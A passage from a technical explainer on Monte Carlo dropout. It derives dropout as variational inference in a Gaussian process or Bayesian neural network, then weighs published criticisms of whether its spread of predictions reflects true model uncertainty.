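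For example, in a network with a single number as input, ReLU units, and zero bias, the inputs 1 and 2 activate the same units, and the function's values at these inputs have a covariance of 1. The inputs 1 and −1 never activate the same unit, so the covariance is 0, and an observation at 1 carries no information about the function at −1.

The next step replaces the integral with an average over $K$ randomly drawn units. (In this section, $K$ is the number of hidden units, not the number of intents.)

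$$\hat{k}(x, x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)\;\sigma(w_j^\top x' + b_j)$$

If four units have the weights 0.5, −1.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the estimate for the inputs 1 and 2 is 1.25, while the exact value is 1. A different draw would give a different estimate, so $\hat{k}$ is a random covariance function. The $K$ sampled units become the hidden units of the network.

The network also needs output weights. Let $\phi_j(x) = \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)/\sqrt{K}$ be the scaled output of unit $j$, draw $K$ independent standard normal numbers $v_j$, and define

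$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j(x)\,v_j .$$

This function has mean zero. Because the $v_j$ are independent and have variance 1, the cross terms vanish when we average $f(x)f(x')$, leaving $\sum_j \phi_j(x)\phi_j(x')$, which equals $\hat{k}(x, x')$. For a fixed set of hidden units, drawing a function from the Gaussian process is therefore the same as drawing random output weights for a network. If the network has several outputs, each gets its own set of weights.

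Write $W_1$ for the matrix of all input weights, $W_2$ for the matrix of output weights and $b$ for the vector of biases. The model is now

$$y = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}}\;\sigma(xW_1 + b)\,W_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $1/\tau$ and all the weights have prior distributions. It is a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer. Nothing so far involves dropout, which enters through the approximation of the posterior.

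### KL divergence and the variational objective

No formula gives the posterior over $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$, which we can write together as $\omega$. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, $q(\omega)$. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(\omega)\,\ln\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}\;d\omega$$

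The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance. If $q$ gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and $p$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.51 but $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.37.

Variational inference puts the approximation first in the divergence. This order heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly penalises missing part of the posterior. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable groups of weight settings, and the region between them has a probability of one in a million. An approximation that matches one group and ignores the other has a divergence of 0.69. One that covers both groups equally but puts a tenth of its probability in the gap has a divergence of 1.06. Minimising the divergence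 therefore selects the first, even though it misses half of the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that variational methods underestimate model uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family.

The divergence from the posterior cannot be computed directly, because the posterior is the unknown. But an identity gets around this:

$$\ln p(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{\int q(\omega)\ln p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega \;-\; \text{KL}\big(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} \;+\; \text{KL}\big(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\big)$$

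The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound lowers the last term, the divergence from the posterior, by the same amount. We can compute or estimate every quantity in the bound. Its first term is higher when $q$ favours weights that predict the training labels well, and its second term lowers the bound as $q$ moves away from the prior, which limits overfitting.

### A mixture that switches units off

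Any family of distributions could serve as $q$. Gal and Ghahramani chose one that reproduces dropout. Consider all the weights leading out of one unit, which form a row $w$ of a weight matrix. Its approximate posterior is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians:

$$q(w) = p\,\mathcal{N}(m, s^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

With probability $p$, the row lies close to $m$, a vector that the network learns, and otherwise it lies close to zero. The width $s$ is the same for both parts. If $s is small enough, a draw from the mixture is almost exactly $m$ or zero. Setting all the weights out of a unit to zero has the same effect on the next layer as setting the unit's output to zero, so drawing from $q$ is the same as drawing a dropout mask, and $p$ is the keep probability. The biases get a single narrow Gaussian and are never dropped.

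The mixture as a whole has a spread even though each of its parts has almost no width. For example, a weight with a learned value of 2 and a keep probability $p$ of 0.9 has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. When $p = 1$, the part at zero and the spread both disappear, leaving ordinary training without dropout.

Other choices of $q$ give other variants of dropout. If $q$ multiplies each row by Gaussian noise with mean 1 instead of by zero or one, the same argument gives multiplicative Gaussian noise, a known alternative to standard dropout.

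### From the bound to the dropout loss

What remains is to show that maximising the evidence lower bound with this $q$ is the same as training with dropout.

The first term of the bound is an average over all possible masks. For regression with Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood of one example is $-\frac{\tau}{2}\lVert y_n - \hat{y}_n\rVert^2$ plus a constant, where $\hat{y}_n$ is the output under a given mask. Averaging over every mask would take far too long, so the derivation uses one random mask for each example, as dropout training does. The resulting estimate of the average is unbiased.

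This term partly explains why the passes should agree near the training data. The average squared error over masks equals the squared error of the mean output plus the variance across masks. If the true value is 10 and three equally likely masks give 9, 10 and 11, the mean is correct, but the average squared error is still 0.67. Training therefore reduces disagreement at the training inputs. It doesn't directly reduce disagreement at inputs far away, where the passes may or may not agree.

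The second term of the bound is the divergence between the mixture and the standard normal prior. For a single Gaussian centred at $m$, this divergence is exactly $\frac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ plus terms that depend only on the width and the number of weights. No such formula exists for the mixture, but Gal and Ghahramani show that if the row has many weights, the mixture's two parts hardly overlap, so one can treat them separately. The part centred at $m$ has weight $p$, so it contributes $\frac{p}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$, and the part centred at zero contributes only a constant.

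Collect the learned vectors $m$ into matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, and write $m_b$ for the learned biases. After flipping the sign and dividing by $\tau N$, the objective is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert y_n - \hat{y}_n\rVert^2 + \frac{p_1}{2\tau N}\lVert M_1\rVert^2 + \frac{p_2}{2\tau N}\lVert M_2\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau N}\lVert m_b\rVert^2 .$$

This is the usual loss for dropout training. The first part is the squared error under random masks, and the rest is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which weights are best.

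Exact dropout requires the width $s$ to be 0, but the divergence from the prior is then infinite. Gal and Ghahramani instead set $s$ to the smallest difference that a computer can represent, for example $10^{-33}$. The logarithm of $s$ is then about −76, a finite constant that does not affect the learned weights, and the random deviations round to zero. The dispute over the method is partly about whether such a distribution is a meaningful posterior.

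For classification, the log-probability of the correct class replaces the squared error and $\tau$ is set to 1, so an intent classifier has no separate noise term. Training on small random batches also fits the derivation, as long as one rescales the loss to represent the full dataset.

After training, $q$ replaces the posterior in the predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) \approx \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\,q(\omega)\,d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega_t)$$

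Each $\omega_t$ is drawn from $q$ by sampling one dropout mask, which justifies averaging $T$ passes. For regression, the variance formula from the previous section adds the noise variance $1/\tau$, which is the same for every pass, to the variance between passes.

### The noise term τ

The derivation also links $\tau$ to the weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani first make the prior more flexible by giving the input weights a variance of $1/l^2$ instead of 1, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. A shorter length-scale allows larger weights and functions that change more quickly. This change to the prior multiplies the penalty on the input weights by $l^2$.

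Suppose an engineer trains with a weight decay of $\lambda$, so that the penalty is $\lambda \lVert M_1\rVert^2$. Matching it to the penalty in the derivation gives

$$\lambda = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $N = 1000$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$,

$$\tau = \frac{0.9 \times 1^2}{2 \times 1000 \times 0.0001} = \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.5 .$$

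The noise variance is $1/4.5$, or about 0.22, and the standard deviation is about 0.47 in the units of the output.

The formula is easy to misapply because many software libraries take the dropout rate instead of the keep probability. Someone who entered 0.1 for $p$ would get $\tau = 0.5$ and a noise variance of 2, nine times too large. The formula also assumes that the loss averages half the squared error, as above, and that the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared weights. If a library halves the penalty, the formula has to be adjusted to match.

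The formula does not measure the noise in the data. If the engineer collects ten times as many examples and keeps the same settings, $\tau$ falls to 0.45 and the implied noise variance rises to 2.2, even if the measurements are as precise as before. To keep the noise variance at 0.22, the engineer would have to lower the weight decay to 0.00001.

For their regression benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani used the formula in reverse, to calculate the weight decay from $\tau$ and the length-scale. They set the length-scale to 0.01 for most datasets, based on the range of the data, and searched for the value of $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out examples. In the example above, a length-scale of 0.01 with $\tau = 4.5$ would require a weight decay of only $10^{-8}$.

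The derivation also requires different weight decay in different parts of the network. Standard networks leave out the factor $\sqrt{1/K}$. The model stays the same without it if the output weights have a prior variance of $1/K$, which multiplies their penalty by $K$. In the example with $l = 1$, a network with 50 hidden units and the same keep probability in both layers needs a weight decay of 0.0001 for the input weights and 0.005 for the output weights. An engineer who uses one value for the whole network can still interpret the result as Bayesian inference, but with a different prior from the standard one.

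### More than one hidden layer

Repeating the construction above for each layer of a deep Gaussian process would produce too many weights. The first process has a matrix of output weights, and the second would add a matrix of input weights, with no non-linearity between them. The product of two random matrices has a complicated distribution, and an ordinary network has only one matrix in that position.

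Gal and Ghahramani therefore give the later layers a covariance function with no input weights:

$$k_2(x, x') = \frac{1}{K_2}\int p(b_2)\;\sigma(x + b_2)^\top \sigma(x' + b_2)\;db_2$$

Here $K_2$ is the number of units in the second hidden layer, and $x$ and $x'$ are outputs of the first process. The integral averages only over the bias vector $b_2$, and they estimate it with a single random draw, which gives the layer its one bias vector. The output weights of the first process then serve as the input weights of the second hidden layer.

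The result is a network with two hidden layers and three weight matrices. Giving each matrix the same two-part mixture leads to dropout before every layer of weights, and further layers follow the same pattern. The weights no longer have to come from a single narrow layer of random units, but the network also matches the original covariance functions less closely, because one draw is a very rough estimate of an average.

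### Where the approximations enter

Gal and Ghahramani describe a dropout network as "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of the deep Gaussian process. Equivalent here means that, given the steps below, the same weights are optimal for both training objectives. A dropout network does not necessarily make the same predictions as an exact deep Gaussian process.

| Part of the derivation | Exact version | Approximation |
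|---|---|---|
| Covariance function of the first layer | Average over all possible units | $K$ sampled units |
| Covariance function of deeper layers | Average over all possible bias vectors | One sampled bias vector |
| Divergence between mixture and prior | No formula | Separate formulas for the two Gaussians, for large $K$ |
| Width of the mixture | Zero, which makes the divergence infinite | About $10^{-33}$, which rounds to zero |
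| Fit to the training data | Average over all masks | One mask for each example |

Using one mask per example adds noise to training but no systematic error, and Gal and Ghahramani note that training converges to the same limit if the step sizes follow a suitable schedule. Sampling the covariance functions matters more because it changes the model, so the posterior is that of a finite network rather than the original Gaussian process.

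The table also leaves out the choice of $q$, which would remain an approximation even if every other step were exact, because under the true posterior a row need not be either zero or equal to one learned vector. Gal and Ghahramani suggest richer alternatives, such as mixtures with more components or Gaussians whose width does not shrink to zero.

### A direct route through Bayesian neural networks

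The argument also works without the Gaussian process. In a companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) start with a neural network, place a standard normal prior on its weights, and approximate the posterior with weight matrices whose units are randomly switched off. The evidence lower bound again leads to the dropout loss with weight decay.

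This route avoids the first two approximations in the table because the finite network is now the intended model. The other approximations remain, including the approximation of the KL term, which the companion paper takes from the Gaussian process derivation.

The direct route also covers networks that may not correspond to a Gaussian process, such as convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Gal and Ghahramani cut the image into overlapping patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and multiply it by the kernels. This turns the convolution into an ordinary matrix product. The dropout argument applies to that product, so one can treat the network as a Bayesian neural network.

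Later accounts often give only this version. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), presents dropout as one of several kinds of random noise in training that correspond to inference in Bayesian neural networks. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout to predict when ball bearings will wear out. It explains the method without a Gaussian process, as sampling weights from a variational distribution, with weight decay in place of the KL term.

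The companion paper also tested the claim about overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, the image classifier from their earlier experiments, on progressively smaller sets of handwritten digits. One version had dropout only near the end of the network and used the ordinary scaled pass. The other had dropout in every layer and averaged 10 stochastic passes. Neither version overfitted on the full dataset. Only the first began to overfit with 15,000 images, but both overfitted with 1,875.

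This fits the Bayesian explanation, but the two versions differed in both dropout placement and prediction method, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the failure on the smallest set to their approximation of the posterior, which they call fairly weak. They accepted this approximation because it adds no parameters, whereas a Gaussian approximation for each weight would double the number.

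Dropout's effect on overfitting can also be explained without a posterior. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) studies training with dropout as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Depending on how the training settings scale with the width, dropout's effect can vanish or become a penalty added to the loss. Reduced overfitting is therefore only weak evidence for the Bayesian interpretation.

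### What the Gaussian process view adds

The Gaussian process view helps to predict how the uncertainty behaves away from the training data. The network's non-linearity determines the covariance function of the Gaussian process, and therefore which functions are plausible under the model before it is fitted to any data.

In the example with one input and no bias, the prior variance of the function at $x$ is $k(x, x)$. For ReLU units, this equals $x^2/2$, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from zero, from 0.7 at $x = 1$ to 7.1 at $x = 10$. For tanh units, the variance cannot exceed 1 because each unit's output lies between −1 and 1. This difference matches the behaviour of the two networks in the carbon dioxide experiment.

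With Gal and Turner's cosine units, the prior variance is the same everywhere. The covariance of two inputs depends only on the distance between them, and for a suitable distribution of frequencies it decreases smoothly as that distance grows. Observations then reduce the uncertainty nearby, and further away it returns to its prior level. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that cosine units with weight decay may suit someone who expects a smooth function and wants the uncertainty to increase far from the data.

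For the same reason, Gal and Ghahramani do not regard dropout uncertainty as calibrated. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on the covariance function the modeller chose, which may not match the world. They argue that the same is true of dropout networks. An engineer who picks ReLU units because they train well has also chosen a prior, and that prior may not suit the messages customers send.

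## Is the spread of dropout predictions Bayesian uncertainty?

The Bayesian reading of Monte Carlo dropout rests on an argument in three steps:

1. Training with dropout minimises a divergence between the distribution of masked weights, $q$, and the true posterior.
2. The distribution that training finds is close to the posterior.
3. The spread of the passes therefore measures model uncertainty.

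The divergence between the dropout distribution and the posterior can still be large after it has been minimised, and a distribution that resembles the posterior in some respects can have the wrong spread.

### Does dropout training minimise a divergence from the posterior?

The KL divergence averages $\ln(q/p)$ under $q$, so it requires that $q$ puts no probability where $p$ has none. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that dropout violates this requirement. Under $q$, the weights leading out of a unit equal either the learned vector $m$ or zero. The prior is Gaussian, so the posterior is a smooth density, which gives every single point a probability of zero. Dropout puts all its probability on single points, so the divergence is undefined.

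Gal and Ghahramani had avoided the problem by replacing the points with extremely narrow Gaussians. Gal's thesis instead restricts the prior to the finite set of numbers a computer can represent. Hron and colleagues, who include Ghahramani, objected that Gal claimed both fixes have the same optimum without detailing the step that connects them. Defining that step as whatever produces the right answer would be circular.

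Their own repair is easiest to see with a single weight, a standard normal prior and a keep probability of 0.9. Suppose we give each of the two points a small width $s$ and compute the divergence from the prior:

| Width $s$ | Divergence for $m = 1$ | Divergence for $m = 2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 6.5 | 7.9 | 1.35 |
| $10^{-33}$ | 75.6 | 77.0 | 1.35 |

The divergence grows without limit as $s$ shrinks, but the difference between two candidate weights stays the same. Training only needs the difference. Hron and colleagues proved that if one subtracts a growing constant that does not depend on the weights, the rest converges to

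$$\text{QKL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln \frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}\right],$$

where $q(\omega)$ is the probability of a point and $p(\omega)$ is the prior's density there. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. For the single weight it equals $\frac{p}{2}m^2 - H(p)$ plus a constant, where $p$ is again the keep probability and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the mask. The term in $m^2$ is the familiar weight decay, so dropout training stays exactly as it was. Both earlier fixes lead to this limit, and the proof does not need the earlier assumption that each row has many weights.

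The repair gives training a well-defined objective, but one weaker than an ordinary KL divergence. Its minimum is not zero, so its value doesn't show how far $q$ is from the posterior. It also no longer gives a lower bound on $\ln p(Y \mid X)$, which makes it unreliable for choosing the prior. *Deep Insights* describes a related problem with the narrow Gaussians. Choosing the length-scale by maximising the bound gives a very long one, and with a small enough $s$ the data have no effect on the model. Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising the new objective gives a sensible approximation of the posterior.

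In one worked case, a Gaussian confined to a line has to approximate a two-dimensional Gaussian. Minimizing the quasi-KL divergence selects the line along the direction of greatest variance. If the true standard deviations are 3 and 1, the best approximation under this objective has a standard deviation of 3 along the line and 0 across it, so it represents no uncertainty in a direction where the true distribution has some.

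*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) makes a separate criticism that is often confused with this one. It concerns a method that multiplies weights by Gaussian noise and uses a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to $1/|w|$. The area under that density near zero is infinite. Unless the data rule out a weight of zero, the area under the unnormalized posterior is infinite too, so there is no proper posterior to approximate. This objection does not apply to Monte Carlo dropout, because Gal and Ghahramani use a Gaussian prior.

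### Is the fitted distribution close to the posterior?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested this on a model small enough for its posterior to be computed exactly. The function to learn was a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps. They drew the true weights at random, added noise to the observations, and fitted the model with dropout and with several Gaussian approximations.

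Each of the ten weights can be on or off, so dropout spreads its probability over $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ weight settings. The true setting was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. The divergence of the exact posterior from the Gaussian approximations was between 0.8 and 4.2, while its divergence from the dropout distribution was infinite.

An infinite divergence does not by itself show that dropout predicts badly. A hundred samples from the exact posterior would almost certainly miss the true weights too, so their divergence would also be infinite, yet averaging over them could give good predictions. The location of dropout's points is the more serious problem. All 1,024 come from one learned vector, either intact or with some entries set to zero. The exact posterior in this test had a single peak, but dropout produces many separate points whatever the data look like. Le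 Folgoc and colleagues call this a "design artefact".

They suggest reading dropout as inference in a different model, in which every weight has a switch that is on with prior probability $p$. A Bayesian would update the switch probabilities too, so if the data clearly showed that a weight was needed, its switch would end up on almost all the time. Dropout instead keeps a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from their prior. On this reading, the randomness behind the spread is set by $p$, which the engineer chose before seeing any data.

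Gal's thesis had explored a similar idea. In the chapter *Deep Insights*, Gal considers a "spike and slab" prior, which sets all the weights out of a unit to zero with some probability and otherwise draws them from a wide Gaussian. The approximate posterior for this prior also switches units off at random, which gives some justification for the odd shape of dropout's distribution. But unlike in standard dropout, the chance of switching a unit off depends on the data, through the size of the unit's learned weights. Gal treats dropout as a proxy for this posterior and suggests that searching over dropout rates partly imitates the dependence on data.

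A poor match between dropout's distribution over weights and the posterior may also be harmless. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for nearly all tasks, the distribution over weights matters only through its effect on predictions. For example, deleting one of a thousand units may barely change the output. The better test of dropout is therefore whether its predictions spread out when the posterior's do.

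### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Model uncertainty should fall as relevant data come in. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions need not fall, and a network with one weight shows why. This network predicts the same number for every input. Suppose the observations average 1, the noise variance is 1, the prior is flat and the keep probability is 0.9.

The exact posterior after $N$ observations is a Gaussian centred on 1 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

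For dropout, let $v$ be the output on a pass that keeps the weight. The other passes output 0, so the average training loss is

$$0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - v)^2 + 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n^2 .$$

Only the first sum depends on $v$, and it is smallest when $v$ is the average of the observations, so $v = 1$. (In a library that divides surviving outputs by $p$, the fitted weight is 0.9, since $0.9/0.9 = 1$.) Each pass outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the outputs have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, whatever the value of $N$.

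| | 10 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the exact posterior | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the dropout passes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The near match at ten observations is a coincidence. If the observations averaged 5, the dropout spread would be 1.5, and if they averaged 0, it would be 0 even after a single observation. The width of the exact posterior does not depend on the average. With 10,000 observations, an output of 0 is a hundred standard deviations from the centre of the posterior, but dropout still gives it a probability of 10%. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, which corrects Osband's original analysis, finds that the spread in a single-layer network does not depend on how much the observations vary either.

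Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proved a related lemma for networks of any architecture. Suppose someone trains a network at a fixed dropout rate and then copies every training example ten times. Copying doesn't change the average loss at any setting of the weights, so the best weights and the spread stay the same. An exact posterior would become narrower, because the copies would count as further observations. They concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", because new data are rarely exact copies of old data.

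The lemma also holds the weight decay fixed, but the Bayesian derivation requires it to fall as the dataset grows, as Foong and colleagues note. Following that rule in the one-weight network makes the problem slightly worse. With a standard normal prior, the fitted output is $N/(N+1)$, so the spread rises from 0.27 at ten observations to 0.30 at ten thousand.

Wider networks have a smaller spread, but for the wrong reason. Suppose $d$ units share the output equally and each has its own mask. Then

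$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{d\,p}} .$$

At a keep probability of 0.9, this ratio is 0.33 for one unit and 0.01 for a thousand. A layer of a thousand units happens to have the right spread for 10,000 observations, but for ten observations its spread is thirty times too small.

The calculation applies only partly to real networks, because they have non-linear units and genuinely new data change their weights. Training also penalises disagreement between passes at the training inputs, so the spread in a region may well shrink as data accumulate there. But at a fixed dropout rate, nothing makes the spread shrink at the same rate as the posterior.

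### Can the dropout rate be learned from the data?

The main reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should be optimized rather than fixed. The keep probability is part of $q$, so one can choose it with the same objective as the weights. For linear regression, *Deep Insights* proves that the best keep probability approaches 1 as the number of observations goes to infinity. In that limit, dropout disappears and $q$ collapses to a point, as an exact posterior would.

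*Concrete Dropout* makes it practical to tune the dropout rate to the data in deep networks. Its loss includes the entropy of the dropout masks, multiplied by the number of units in the layer and divided by the number of training examples. The entropy is greatest at a dropout rate of 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5, most strongly in wide layers with little data. Fitting the data accurately favours a lower rate, and this effect outweighs the entropy term as the dataset grows.

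The learned dropout rates behaved as intended in several experiments. On handwritten digits, they fell as the training set grew, reaching zero in the first two layers. In a control task, a simulated agent pushed a cart to balance a pendulum. Its model uncertainty fell as it collected more episodes, and it earned about the same reward as an agent with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1.

Osband and colleagues answered that learning the rate improves the approximation but guarantees neither how fast it converges nor how far it lies from exact Bayesian inference. The one-weight network bears them out. With a standard normal prior and observations that average 1, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

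$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{N^2}{2(N+1)} .$$

With ten observations, the learned dropout rate is about 1% and the spread is 0.09, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30. With a hundred observations, the spread is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ and the posterior's standard deviation is 0.10. The spread never shrinks when the rate is fixed, but it shrinks far too quickly when the rate is learned. This is because dropout can represent uncertainty about this weight only by sometimes setting it to zero, and zero fits the data very badly after only a few observations.

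With large networks, dropout can overestimate uncertainty instead. The experiment on noisy points along a straight line used three hidden layers of 1,024 units and noise with a standard deviation of 1. *Concrete Dropout* reports dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.4 even with 10,000 points. In the thesis version, the model uncertainty stayed above 0.5 throughout. With 10,000 points, someone who knew that the function was a straight line would have a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. A flexible network should be less certain than that, though probably not by so much.

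Choosing the dropout rate by the variational objective can also make predictions worse. In another experiment in *Deep Insights*, the objective and the test log-likelihood improved together when the noise precision $\tau$ was 20 or 50. When $\tau$ was 10, the objective was best at a dropout rate of 0.5, but the network predicted better with no dropout. The problem went away with a thousand times as much data. One possible explanation in the chapter is that the dropout rate is part of the model, not the approximation, which is close to what Le Folgoc and colleagues later argued.

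*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts the dropout rate while the network is in use, based on how much information dropout removes. On synthetic data, its intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a fixed rate of 0.1 as the noise increased. The final rate did not depend on the starting rate, but it did depend on a threshold for acceptable information loss, which the engineer still has to choose.

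### Does uncertainty rise between clusters of data?

Foong and colleagues proved that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, the variance of the passes is a convex function of the input at any dropout rate. The variance between any two points therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the training data form two clusters and the variance is low at both, it must also be low in the gap between them, where one would expect uncertainty to rise.

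The proof is short. The masks act after the hidden layer, so each hidden unit has the same output on every pass. Because the masks are independent, the variances of the units' contributions add up:

$$\text{Var}\,f(x) = p(1-p)\sum_{j} v_j^2\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)^2$$

Here $v_j$ is the output weight of unit $j$ and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. Each term is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so the sum is also convex.

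In a network with two units, one that outputs $x$ for positive inputs and one that outputs $-x$ for negative inputs, output weights of 1 and a keep probability of 0.9 give the predictions a standard deviation of 0.3 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The standard deviation is zero at $x = 0$, in the middle of the gap.

A convex variance doesn't by itself prove that the approximation is at fault, since exact Bayesian linear regression has one too. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with two references for the exact posterior: a matching Gaussian process and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample weights. They used two clusters of points in a plane and networks with 50 hidden units. Both references showed much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout's uncertainty was no higher in the gap than near the data, so the approximation had lost the extra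 uncertainty that the Bayesian model has there.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that a large enough one can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance at any dropout rate. This result fails if dropout is also applied to the inputs, as the original theory calls for, and it doesn't show that training will find the right weights. In their experiments with up to four hidden layers, the dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Extra depth did not help. When they started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty, further optimisation removed it, which casts doubt on the objective as well as on the family of distributions.

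They then tested whether this matters when a program uses the uncertainty to make choices. The models predicted a quantity from 14 measurements of a ship's propulsion system. Each model started with five labelled examples, then 50 times received the label of the example it was most uncertain about. A control version picked examples at random. The table gives the RMSE on test data.

| Hidden layers | Dropout, most uncertain | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, most uncertain | Gaussian process, random |
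|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by dropout's uncertainty tripled the error compared with choosing at random. With more layers it made little difference, while choosing by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. The one-layer dropout network's uncertainty did not fall in clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept selecting examples from them. Osband's objection predicts this kind of failure.

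*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) offers a partial defence of deep networks. It found that with three hidden layers of 100 units, uncertainty rose noticeably between clusters, though less than under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But that test used mean-field inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, so it does not directly show that dropout behaves the same way. The number of inputs is a better reason for caution about Foong and colleagues' results. When there are hundreds of inputs, as in a language classifier, a new message will seldom lie directly between training messages. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may matter less in such cases, although their ship example shows that related failures can occur with 14 inputs.

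### The 2025 comparison with Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a similar test on curves made by adding a sine wave to a random parabola. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, left out everything between −0.5 and 0.5, and also checked predictions beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled.

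The 95% intervals of both Bayesian methods widened in the gap and beyond the data, while the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals widened across the whole range. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a circular hole in the training data, but its variance was no higher there than outside. These networks had two hidden layers, so the flat profile was not a consequence of the convexity theorem.

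Retraining the dropout network from different random starts changed the predicted curve, but the width of the intervals stayed flat in every run. The combined spread of predictions from several runs did widen in the gap and beyond the data, much as in the Bayesian methods, because separately trained networks make similar predictions where they have data and diverge elsewhere. The match was even closer for networks trained without dropout, so the useful variation seems to have come from the random starts.

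These are small regression problems, and the settings differed between methods. For example, the Bayesian network used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU units, which affects how uncertainty grows away from the data. The Gaussian process's covariance function always returns uncertainty to its prior level far from the data, so its intervals widened partly because of that choice. A different dropout rate, or a learned one, might have changed the dropout results. Djupskås and colleagues write that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that dropout closely tracks the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, and they agree with what Foong and colleagues found in deeper networks.

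### Dropout as an ensemble of thinned networks

Monte Carlo dropout can be described accurately without a Bayesian posterior. Each mask defines a thinned network, training fits all of these networks together with shared weights, and each pass samples one of them. Using the mean as a prediction is justified because averaging several imperfect predictors often reduces error, and the accuracy gains don't depend on any theory of uncertainty.

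The spread shows how much a prediction depends on particular units. If removing a few units changes the predicted label from billing enquiry to shipping enquiry, the classification is fragile. Fragile classifications are plausibly wrong more often, but whether they are is an empirical question for each classifier and its messages. The thinned networks share their weights and come from the same training run, so they can make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between networks trained separately.

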